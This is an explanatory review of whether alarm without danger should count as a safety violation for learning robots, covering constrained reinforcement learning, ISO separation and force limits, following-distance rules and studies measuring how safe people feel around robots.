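# Perceived Safety and Physical Safety as Targets for Learned Constraints

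## The question, an example and how a constraint is learned

People judge a machine that works near them by both its physical safety and its perceived safety. A machine is physically safe when the probability and severity of injury or damage are low enough, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Perceived safety is how safe a person judges or feels themselves to be around the machine. Robotics has mostly worked to the physical standard, and for a long time "safety" in the field meant only that, as Sinha, Dixit and colleagues note in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026). They add that a robot which never causes a hazard "can still *feel* unsafe". The difference now affects how machines learn, because robots, automated vehicles and software agents increasingly learn what they must not do from human judgements, and people call behavior unsafe both when it is dangerous and when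 it merely alarms them. Should an AI agent treat behavior that alarms people but injures no one as a safety violation?

A home robot carries a cold, empty frying pan from the stove to the sink, past someone reading in a chair. The robot cannot hit the reader, because it passes 1.2 m away, cannot leave its path, and cannot reach the chair even with its arm fully stretched and the pan in its gripper. The reader glances up, sees the pan passing at speed, flinches, and goes back to their book. This example involves alarm, meaning fear, startle or a sense of danger in response to a machine's behavior, but no actual danger.

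People do flinch at robots that pose little physical threat. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) sat 29 people in front of a tablet, gave them a quiz to keep them busy, and had a robot arm approach. Two coders checked the video for twitches, freezes and other signs of startle or surprise. These were most frequent on the first approach, which the participants did not expect. The arm stopped 25 cm or less from the tablet, much closer than the 1.2 m between the pan and the chair, so the experiment did not measure how often people flinch at 1.2 m, and our example assumes that they do. That distance is the boundary between personal and social space in the scheme Kirschner and colleagues use.

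They also warn that a startled person's sudden movement can lead to injury. If the reader had knocked hot tea into their lap, the burn would count under physical safety like any other burn. The example leaves out the tea so that it involves only alarm.

*Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), defines a hazard as a condition that may cause harm, and risk as the likelihood and severity of that harm. A constraint specifies a requirement, and a violation occurs when the machine fails to meet it. By these definitions, the flinch is a violation only if somebody has written a requirement against causing flinches or taught the robot one. The definitions don't settle the question in dispute, which is whether anybody should.

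### Danger and alarm come apart

Behavior can be dangerous or harmless, and it can alarm people or leave them calm. That makes four combinations.

| | People are alarmed | People are calm |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | The robot swings a chef's knife close to someone's hand, and they jump back. | The robot slowly and gently hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. |
| **Harmless** | The robot carries the pan past the chair, and the reader flinches. | The robot folds towels across the room, and the reader ignores it. |

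The blueberry example comes from Sinha and colleagues, who use it to illustrate dangers that depend on what an object is and who receives it. *Keeping Kids Safe at Meals*, a fact sheet for parents by Dustin, Daines and colleagues (2025), lists round foods among the particular choking hazards for children under four and advises cutting blueberries lengthwise into halves or quarters. The robot's movement does not reveal the danger. Its hand moves slowly, its grip is light, and the child reaches out for the fruit, so a guest who does not know the advice thinks the robot is being careful. If the child chokes, even that may be quiet, since the signs in the fact sheet include an inability to cry or make any noise.

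If a learning system's training data held only cases like the knife and the towels, a rule against danger and a rule against alarm would fit the data equally well, and nobody could tell from the robot's record which one it had learned. The difference would show up later, in cases like a pan or a blueberry.

The pan case is common enough to worry robot designers. *Virtual Barriers in Augmented Reality for Safe and Effective Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021) cites Lasota and Shah's finding that people working close to a robot can have low perceived safety and little comfort if the robot only avoids impending collisions.

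### Reward, cost and a budget

A learning robot follows a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each possible action) in every situation. Designers shape the policy with a reward, a number for each step that is higher when the task goes better. In the pan example, the robot might lose one point for every second it takes to reach the sink. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward.

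A robot that learns from reward alone will trade safety for speed wherever the trade pays. Gao and colleagues point to Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, where systems without constraints earned high rewards while running up safety costs. The standard remedy is a second number. A cost function says how much each action or state counts against a constraint, and the designers set a budget *d* for the total. The robot's problem becomes: maximize expected reward subject to expected cost ≤ *d*. Written out in full, it is

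$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, *s* and *a* are the situation and the action at step *t*, *r* is the reward, and *c* is the cost. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over many runs, because the kitchen differs from run to run. Researchers call this setup a constrained Markov decision process.

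A common way to solve this problem is to maximize the reward minus a multiplier λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. Training raises λ for as long as the estimated cost stays above the budget.

The constraint limits the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause collisions. Suppose a collision costs 1, the budget is 0.01 and later steps count in full. A policy that hits somebody on one trip in a hundred then meets the budget exactly. Gao and colleagues stress that a budget on expected cost does not make any single run safe. Only a budget of zero rules out every violation, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if all of them are zero. In practice, training meets even that budget only approximately.

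None of this machinery settles what *c* should count. Suppose the robot has three ways of getting the pan to the sink, with these made-up figures:

| Route | Time | Chance of hitting the reader | Chance of a flinch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the chair at normal speed | 20 s | 0 | 40% |
| Past the chair slowly | 35 s | 0 | 10% |
| Round through the hall | 60 s | 0 | 0 |

If the cost function counts collisions, all three routes have zero cost and the robot takes the fastest. If it assigns a cost of 1 to each flinch and the budget is 0.1, the fastest route is over budget and the robot slows down. If the budget is zero, the robot goes through the hall every time. The reward is the same in all three cases, and none of them involves any danger.

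### Costs from physics and costs from people

Designers can compute a cost from physical quantities such as distance, force or a record of collisions. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot policies that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement. A run breaks a limit if, for instance, contact force exceeds 200 newtons, an object that the robot should leave alone shifts by more than 5 mm, or something it is carrying tilts by more than 15 degrees. Each threshold comes from an outside reference, such as a safety standard or a hardware limit, rather than from how the tested policies behaved. On the kitchen tasks, between 38 and 56 percent of the runs that completed the job broke at least one limit, depending on the policy. But the simulated scenes contain no people, so none of the checks could register a flinch. The pan robot would pass them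 all, provided it held the pan level.

The alternative is to infer the cost from human feedback, which produces a learned constraint. This is useful because, as Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) observe in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, it is hard to write a function that covers every aggressive lane change and risky overtake, and people judge safety differently. In their method, an evaluator watches a run divided into segments and marks a segment unsafe if the machine enters an unsafe state at any point in it. A neural network learns from these marks which states should carry a cost. Other systems learn from corrections, in which an operator takes over the controls, or from presses of a stop button.

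None of these signals includes the person's reason. If the reader presses stop as the pan goes by, the log records the time and the situation, but not whether they feared being hit or just disliked something looming over them. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, list potential collisions and "uncomfortable maneuvers" among unsafe outcomes, and a single cost function has to cover them all. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) similarly starts from the observation that people's preferences reflect an unknown mixture of objectives.

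The experiments mostly avoid this difficulty. In the tests by Chirra and colleagues, a script generated the marks from a known cost function, so none of them reflected a person's fear. Li and colleagues assume that human feedback is free of noise and inconsistency. That is a strong assumption in the pan example, because one rater (a person whose judgements train or test the system) might mark the clip unsafe because it made them jump, while another marks it safe because the arm cannot reach, even if each rater is consistent.

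The learned cost function strongly affected the results when Li and colleagues compared several methods on the same simulated navigation task, each with a cost budget of 40. Training with the true cost function gave a reward of about 9 and a true cost of 38. When they instead learned the cost with the usual statistical model of people's comparisons, the reward was again about 9, but the true cost rose to 51, because that model underestimates the cost of the rare runs in which one accident leads to another. The method of Chirra and colleagues had a true cost of only 4 but a reward of −2, which means the robot was so cautious that it got nothing useful done. Li and colleagues think this was likely because the method overestimated the cost. Their own corrected model came close to the true cost function's results on both reward and cost.

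Designers can also use another model as the judge. In *ShieldVLA* (2026), a model that interprets images and text scores the robot's behavior against a written rubric, so people don't have to label costs by hand. Whether a flinch counts then depends on the rubric's wording and how the model interprets it.

### Four roles for alarm

Suppose the designers do know that the reader flinched. They could give that fact four different roles.

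A moment of fear could be a harm in itself, like a small bruise, even when it leads to no other harm. The cost function should then penalize the flinch directly, even though the pan could not reach the chair.

Designers could also treat alarm as a soft constraint, which a large enough gain may outweigh. They would then have to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one flinch. With the figures above, if the answer is less than 50 seconds, the robot should go past at normal speed. Between 50 and 250 seconds it should slow down, and above 250 it should take the hall. A household might set this number without any view about whether alarm is a harm, simply because people who keep getting startled will switch the robot off. Somebody who does think alarm is a harm can still let a pan fire outweigh it.

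A veto makes alarm a hard constraint, a limit that the robot may not trade for anything, so the formula's budget for flinches is zero. The robot goes through the hall no matter how long that takes. If the flat has no hall, the robot leaves the pan on the stove until the reader gets up.

Finally, the designers could treat alarm purely as evidence of danger, so that a flinch matters only because it changes their estimate of the chance of injury. Suppose one pass in a thousand is dangerous, and people flinch at half of the dangerous passes and a tenth of the harmless ones. After a flinch, the chance that the pass was dangerous rises to about 1 in 200. That is five times the original chance, but most such flinches are still false alarms. The flinch at the pan is a false alarm in this example, because the designers already know that the arm cannot reach. When nobody flinches, the estimated chance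 of danger falls to about 1 in 1,800. If the designers also treated people's calm as evidence in the blueberry case, they would lower their estimate of the risk just as the child put the fruit in its mouth.

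## Physical safety and how it is measured

To separate danger from alarm in a cost function, designers need a measure of danger that does not depend on how people feel. Engineers have used such measures for machines for decades, mostly in factories, and they use similar ones for road vehicles.

### Harm, risk and safety

The usual definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is written for committees that draft standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk again means the likelihood and severity of harm. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, so a safe machine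 can still hurt somebody. The guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected only from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm.

ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard for machine designers, defines harm more narrowly than Guide 51, as physical injury or damage to health. It leaves out pets, property and the environment, so a robot that breaks a vase has caused harm under Guide 51 but not under ISO 12100. Neither definition mentions fear, and people disagree about whether "damage to health" includes it. *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017) counts adverse psychological effects among the harms to prevent.

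Control engineers define physical safety without mentioning harm at all. As Sinha and colleagues put it, a robot is physically safe if it avoids an unsafe subset of the physical states of itself and its environment. If *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, including everyone's position and speed, and *F* is the set of unsafe states, the requirement is

$$x(t)\notin F\quad\text{for all } t$$

Defining physical safety as staying outside a set of failure states *F* is precise enough to allow proofs, but the designer has to decide what goes into *F*. Being outside *F* now is also not enough. If a robot needs 15 cm to stop and is moving toward a hand 10 cm away, it will hit the hand even if it starts braking immediately. The controller therefore has to keep the robot in states from which it can still stop in time.

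One common tool is a control barrier function, a number that is at least zero while the robot is in a safe state. The controller changes any command that would push it below zero. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calculates this number from the smallest distance there would be between the robot and the person while the robot brakes, rather than from the current distance, which may be much larger.

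### Keeping people at a distance

Robots can work beside people without a fence if they either stop before anyone reaches them or hit gently enough not to injure anyone. Engineers call stopping in time speed and separation monitoring. The distance between robot and person has to cover everything that happens from the moment the sensors detect the person until the robot stands still. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives a formula for this protective separation distance. With the terms that *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists, it is

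$$S_p = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here *v*<sub>h</sub> is the person's speed toward the robot and *v*<sub>r</sub> is the robot's speed toward the person. The robot takes time *T*<sub>r</sub> to react and *T*<sub>s</sub> to stop, and travels *S*<sub>s</sub> while stopping. *C* allows for how far a hand can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. *Z*<sub>d</sub> and *Z*<sub>r</sub> allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

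Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s toward a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in 0.3 s:

| What the distance covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The robot moves while braking | given | 0.15 |
| Allowances for intrusion and measurement error | given | 0.20 |
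| **Total** | | **1.09** |

More than half of the total depends on how fast the person is assumed to move. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the speeds set by another standard, ISO 13855, which are 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* uses 0.8 m/s, on the grounds that the workspace is small. With the other figures unchanged, 2.0 m/s gives a distance of 1.25 m and 0.8 m/s gives 0.77 m. If these figures applied to the robot with the frying pan, which passes 1.2 m from the chair, it would meet the requirement at 0.8 or 1.6 m/s and fail it at 2.0 m/s, although the reader in the chair flinches whichever speed is assumed.

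In practice, the robot usually slows down before it has to stop. The robot cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a laser scanner to monitor a protective field and a wider warning field around it. The robot runs at full speed while the warning field is empty, slows steadily as a person comes closer, and stops when the person enters the protective field.

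Walking robots make the calculation harder. A humanoid can walk toward the boundary, so its speed adds to the person's. Its stopping time also depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, so engineers have to use the longest stopping time they have measured.

### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people, but only gently. This requires a limit for each part of the body, which ISO/TS 15066 bases on pain. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) describes how these limits were set. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. Earlier recommendations from German accident insurers supplied further values. These values all apply to slow, sustained pressure. For impacts shorter than half a second,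 the specification allows at least twice as much, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

A robot can't feel the force of a collision before it happens, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, *m*<sub>R</sub> and *m*<sub>H</sub>, with a spring of stiffness *k* between them for the soft tissue. When the spring is fully compressed, both masses move at the same speed, and the kinetic energy they have lost is stored in the tissue. Setting that energy equal to what the tissue can store at the maximum force *F*<sub>max</sub> gives

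$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v_{\max}^2=\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}$$

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 8 kg hits a forearm, which the specification counts as 2 kg. If the tissue takes 40 newtons to compress by a millimetre and the limit for an impact is 170 newtons, the robot may move at about 0.67 m/s. If the arm is trapped against a table, it cannot recoil, and the lower limit for slow pressure applies. With that limit at 100 newtons, the permitted speed falls to about 0.18 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification lowers the force limit for slow contact but does not change the masses to account for trapping. They recommend doing both.

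The pain data are weaker than the formula suggests. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary because they come from unverified data in a literature survey. They tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, raising the load until it began to hurt slightly. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense up before each load. The results therefore exclude any effect that watching a robot arm approach might have on pain.

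The results did not match the Mainz data well. For the abdomen, the 90th percentile of the pain thresholds in the Mainz study was 335 newtons per square centimetre, compared with 49 in a small control group that Behrens and colleagues tested with the same kind of metal block. The doubling for brief impacts matched the results better on average. Blunt impacts began to hurt at 1.8 times the force at which slow pressure did, but on the forehead the ratio was only about 1.3.

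Behrens and colleagues set their proposed limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, the percentile also used for part of ISO/TS 15066. At such a limit, three in four workers would feel some pain. They would probably not be injured, because bruising and swelling start at around three times the pain limits. Behrens and colleagues also ask whether pain-based limits are too cautious, since they make robots slow.

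The ISO limits may be too high for sharp edges. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites experiments in which they did not prevent skin damage when a sharp or edged part pressed on a clamped body part. When the body part could move freely, critical skin injuries occurred only at speeds 5 to 20 times higher.

Both protections are now part of the main standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) describes ISO/TS 15066 as fully absorbed into the 2025 edition, but the standard itself (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025) says it incorporates "most" of the requirements. The separation-distance formulas are in a binding annex. The contact limits are unchanged but are in an annex that only gives guidance, although the main text refers to it and requires force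 and pressure measurements. The standard covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults and the public has little or no access, so it does not cover a kitchen with a one-year-old in it.

### Following distance on the road

Measures of physical safety in traffic mostly concern how much time or space is left before a collision, because cars cannot be made safe by keeping contact gentle. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. A car travelling at 25 m/s, 30 m behind a truck travelling at 15 m/s, has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Limits on acceleration and jerk also matter, but mainly for comfort.

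Time to collision can miss the danger of following too closely. If two cars travel at the same speed, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite, even if they are only 5 m apart on a motorway. If the front car then brakes hard, the driver behind has almost no chance of avoiding a crash.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, deals with this by assuming the worst. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at *b*<sub>max</sub>. The rear car keeps accelerating at *a*<sub>max</sub> during its response time ρ, and only then brakes, at a rate of at least *b*<sub>min</sub>. With *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> as the speeds of the rear and front cars, the minimum following distance is

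$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

The first three terms together give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car travels. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, and the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² before braking at 4 m/s², while the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car then has to stay about 40 m back. If the designers assume that the rear car also brakes at 8 m/s², about 13 m is enough. Gaps between about 13 m and 40 m therefore count as safe only under the harder-braking assumption, which may be wrong if the road is wet.

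The word "responsibility" limits the aim to never causing a collision, so an automated car can follow the rule perfectly and still be hit from behind.

### A robot can pass the test and still be dangerous

Injuries are usually too rare for researchers to measure a robot's safety by counting them. If a robot works for *n* hours without injuring anyone, the usual statistical rule allows 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing that a robot injures fewer than one person per million hours would take about three million hours without an injury. Robotaxi fleets drive enough for researchers to compare crash rates, but a laboratory training a kitchen robot has far less data.

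No one would want to collect enough examples of injuries to train on. Sinha and colleagues note that robot datasets mostly contain successful outcomes, and that recording dangerous situations may itself endanger people.

Learning systems therefore train on proxies for danger that are easier to measure. The cost might be 1 whenever someone is closer than the protective distance or contact force exceeds a limit. This gives the robot plenty to learn from without anyone getting hurt. The proxy will sometimes be too cautious, as when a robot slows for someone who is walking away. More seriously, a robot can satisfy the proxy and still be dangerous.

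The uncut blueberry is one hazard that no limit on speed or force would catch. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot carrying a hot drink past a person. A nudge well within the contact limits could spill the drink on somebody's arm. In another of the paper's examples, a robot moves a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot's arm never touches the pitcher, but the cord drags it off the table, and it would injure somebody whose foot was underneath.

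ISO 10218-2 gives the example of a small hot metal bolt and a large box of paper tissues, which create very different risks in the same kind of robot application. In a factory, distance and force limits are only part of a risk assessment, in which someone who knows what the robot will carry looks for hazards like the hot bolt. A home robot that learns from the limits alone gets no such check of what it carries.

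Some newer systems try to supply the missing context. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot arm with a safety filter that restricted its movements differently depending on whether it held a dry sponge or a cup of water. They also discuss CORE, a system that infers safety rules from a robot's camera images and enforces them. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, CORE's remaining failures came from misinterpreting the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place. The robot did not cross boundaries that were correctly placed. This suggests that the harder problem, at least for this system, is identifying what is dangerous, which better control won't solve.

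### Judgements behind the numbers

Gao and colleagues describe safety as keeping risks within stated limits. Those limits depend on values that people chose, including the walking speed in the separation formula, the percentile of pain thresholds and the braking rates. People also chose which harms each standard covers. ISO 12100 excludes harm to domestic animals, while ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, includes harm to domestic animals and property where relevant.

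Physical safety remains distinct from perceived safety even with these choices. The choices concern injury, and evidence about injuries can show that they were wrong, as with the sharp edges. A person's fear of the robot doesn't change its braking distance. Still, two engineers who agree on every measurement could disagree about whether the robot is safe, because they accept different levels of risk.

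The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 describes risk evaluation as a "judgment" of whether designers have reduced risk as much as they intended. A draft of the next edition keeps the old definition of harm. According to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), which reproduces part of the text, the draft also adds Guide 51's definition of tolerable risk, with legal requirements as a minimum. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists the draft as open for public comment until 14 September 2026.

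Two earlier drafts had received negative votes. IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision, Evolution, and Conflict with Regulation* (2026), a set of slides from April that gives France's position, calls the same definition "too vague and subjective" unless the standard ties it clearly to the risk that remains after protective measures. France worries that manufacturers could use the definition to justify leaving in risks they could have reduced. A note in the July draft partly addresses this concern by explaining that tolerable risk is usually the point at which further feasible measures would no longer reduce the risk significantly. People again have to judge what counts as feasible or significant.

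## Perceived safety and how it is measured

To find out how safe a person feels around a robot, researchers have to ask the person or watch how they react, and researchers do not fully agree on what they are trying to measure.

A much-quoted definition comes from the Godspeed questionnaires, a set of rating scales for robots that Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, quote it as "the user's perception of the level of danger when interacting with a robot", together with the user's comfort. People can be very uncomfortable while perceiving little danger, like a passenger who gets carsick in a car that they think is driving safely. Rubagotti and colleagues surveyed 114 papers and found that researchers also write about psychological, mental or subjective safety, and that the most common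 related term was "comfort". Many results about perceived safety therefore come from asking people about comfort.

Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2022), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, define perceived safety even more broadly. Their definition requires that the person find the robot familiar and that the robot not cause distrust, discomfort or a lack of control, so nobody who is uncomfortable can count as feeling safe. A later paper from the same group, *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* (Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023), avoids this problem. It treats comfort, trust, sense of control, familiarity, predictability and context of use as factors that influence perceived safety, so a factor can change while perceived safety stays the same.

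Trust may concern whether a robot can do its job rather than whether it is dangerous. Someone who doesn't trust a robot vacuum cleaner to reach under the sofa can still feel perfectly safe beside it. People feel anxiety ahead of some event, but that event need not be an injury. A student can be anxious about giving a wrong answer to a quiz robot without thinking that the robot will hurt them. People can also recognize a danger without feeling anxious, as when an experienced worker calmly stays out of reach of a press that they know could crush their hand. Having control is also different from feeling safe. A train passenger usually feels safe without being able to steer or brake, while a learner driver may feel unsafe despite being able to do both.

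### Asking people and watching them

The Godspeed scale for perceived safety asks people to rate themselves between anxious and relaxed, calm and agitated, and quiescent and surprised. None of these items mentions danger, so the nervous student would count as feeling unsafe. The pairs also run in different directions, which leads to scoring mistakes. Researchers check a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 if people's answers to its items rise and fall together. The usual minimum is 0.7. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the safety scale had an alpha of −0.27 because one item was scored in the wrong direction. The researchers reversed the item but still dropped the scale because they decided it was a poor fit for perceived safety. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) reports an alpha of only 0.63 from 38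 people, even with the items scored in the right direction.

The discomfort part of the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) also mixes danger with other qualities. People rate whether a robot is aggressive, awful, scary, awkward, dangerous or strange, and a robot can easily be awkward and strange without seeming dangerous. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) focuses on danger and had an alpha of 0.90 in a test with a walking robot.

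People fill in all of these questionnaires after the encounter, so each answer covers the approach, the pass and the departure together. Someone who was frightened for a second and then relieved may give the same rating as someone slightly uneasy throughout.

Sensors can follow a person's reactions from moment to moment. Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, are also hard to fake. But they measure arousal, the strength of an emotion, which can also come from enjoyment. Rubagotti and colleagues report that Kulić and Croft also recorded activity in the muscle people use to frown, hoping to separate good feelings from bad ones. This didn't work with a moving robot arm, although models they later fitted to each person did better. Exercise also raises the heart rate, which makes these sensors hard to use in studies of people walking. Rubagotti and colleagues found no physiological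 studies of mobile robots or drones up to 2020. Even with seated participants, Akalin and colleagues had to discard the wristband data of 11 out of 27 people because the signal was too poor. They also tried software that reads facial expressions from video, but it correctly identified whether a person's perceived safety was above or below their own average only about 57 percent of the time.

Researchers can instead observe avoidance, such as how much distance people keep, or startle, as Kirschner and colleagues' video coders did. These measures don't depend on how a question is worded, but they are affected by the room. The reader in the chair cannot step back from the frying pan, and a person in a wide hall may give a robot extra space out of politeness. Behavior and ratings also don't always match. In *Safe Spot* (2024), an experiment with a robot dog, people who had met such a robot in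 person before rated it less safe than people who knew it only from media (3.3 against 3.5), but the experiment found no evidence that the two groups kept different distances from it.

Finally, people can report their feelings during the encounter with a joystick, a handheld device or a stop button. *CALM* (2026), for instance, studies where people intervene as a humanoid walks toward their chair. A button press records when someone wanted the robot to stop, but not any milder unease before that. The absence of a press is even harder to interpret, because the person may have felt safe, frozen in fright, or not wanted to spoil the experiment. A robot that learned from the button would treat all three as approval.

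Each method misses something different, so combining them makes sense. Many of the papers Rubagotti and colleagues surveyed still used only questionnaires, probably because questionnaires are cheap.

### The rude quiz robot

Akalin and colleagues tried to lower comfort, trust and control one at a time. Each of their 27 participants, mostly university students from non-technical subjects, played a quiz with Pepper, a friendly-looking humanoid robot 120 cm tall. After a normal round, the robot misbehaved in four ways.

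In one round it belittled every answer, even the correct ones. In another it announced an error, went to sleep for 30 seconds, then rolled toward the participant with an alarm sounding, stopped about 0.6 m away, opened and closed its hands, and carried on with the quiz. In a third it came equally close, set arithmetic problems and demanded an answer every second and a half. In the last it stopped responding and marked correct answers wrong. The participants filled in questionnaires after every round. Higher numbers are better in every column:

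| What the robot did | Perceived safety (1–5) | Comfort (1–7) | Control (1–8) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the quiz normally | 3.70 | 5.02 | 5.30 | 86 |
| Belittled the answers | 3.34 | 3.99 | 4.25 | 70 |
| Behaved oddly for a while | 3.54 | 4.55 | 5.10 | 74 |
| Came close and demanded answers | 2.97 | 3.56 | 2.82 | 68 |
| Broke down | 2.90 | 3.41 | 3.98 | 43 |

Perceived safety fell significantly below the normal round only when the robot demanded answers or broke down. It did not fall significantly when the robot rolled up with an alarm sounding, although this looks like its most threatening behavior. Akalin and colleagues suggest that this odd behavior was too brief and too irrelevant to the game to matter. Distance can't explain why the demands lowered perceived safety significantly and the alarm did not, because the robot stopped 0.6 m away in both cases.

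The table also shows that comfort, sense of control and trust can change differently from perceived safety. Belittling people made them significantly less comfortable without significantly changing how safe they felt. Demanding answers reduced their sense of control the most and the breakdown reduced trust the most, but the two had almost the same effect on perceived safety.

Across the rounds, perceived safety correlated strongly with comfort (0.78) and control (0.72), and slightly less with trust (0.67). These correlations are probably too high, because the perceived-safety questionnaire itself includes questions about whether people felt comfortable and in control and whether the robot was reliable.

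People also reacted very differently to the same robot. The 10 men gave an average safety rating of 3.67 and the 17 women 3.06, and participants who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as anxiety, felt less safe. Whether the faults came early or late in the session made no difference.

### Slower and farther away

For factory arms, the evidence mostly supports keeping the robot slow and far from people. Rubagotti and colleagues report that people generally felt safer when the arm was slower or farther away, and that they accepted higher speeds at larger distances. One of the studies they cover, by Arai and colleagues, recommends a distance of at least 2 m and a speed of at most 0.5 m/s to avoid mental strain. That distance is nearly twice the protective distance of 1.09 m in the worked example for physical safety, even though the robot in that example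 was moving twice as fast. In the Perceived Danger study, people also rated the walking robot more dangerous when it walked fast, though the difference was small (2.37 against 2.09).

*Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) tested higher speeds. In the study, 32 volunteers each walked toward a wheeled robot five times in a hallway 3.2 m wide. Half of them met it at 1.4 m/s and half at 2.8 m/s. The volunteers thought the robot was driving itself, but an operator was steering it. They rated each pass from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable). The average rating was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher.

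Distance had a less regular effect. Ratings rose steeply as the closest distance between person and robot increased from around 0.5 m, then levelled off. The sideways gap as the robot passed had no significant effect, though ratings appeared to peak at a gap of about 0.75 to 1.0 m. The best single predictor was projected time to collision, which combines distance with speed. It works like the time to collision used for cars, but it depends only on how far apart the person and the robot are and how fast that distance is shrinking, so it has a value even if their paths will not cross. Passes with a longer minimum time felt more comfortable, but the correlation was still only 0.27.

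Jafari and colleagues then combined six such measurements into a predictor of comfort that a robot could use in its cost function. The predictor marked 82 passes as comfortable, and the volunteers had rated 64 of those comfortable. It marked 63 as uncomfortable, but the volunteers had rated 31 of those comfortable. A robot that relied on it would often slow down or swerve for people who would have been comfortable anyway. These figures overstate the predictor's accuracy, because the researchers tested it on the same passes they had used to build it.

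A further experiment shows that a slower robot can be less comfortable. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, compared the operator's driving with software that steered by projected time to collision. The software drove more slowly than the operator's 1.4 m/s and kept about the same distance (0.99 m against 0.95 m), yet people found it less comfortable. The difference in comfort is only just significant (p = 0.05), and the two papers may share their operator-driven trials, since each has 158 of them. People also rated the operator's driving as clearly smoother, which may explain why they found it more comfortable. On an outdoor sidewalk, the same software made the robot stop, back up slightly and readjust before it went on. Jafari and colleagues say it is still unknown what makes a movement seem smooth to a pedestrian.

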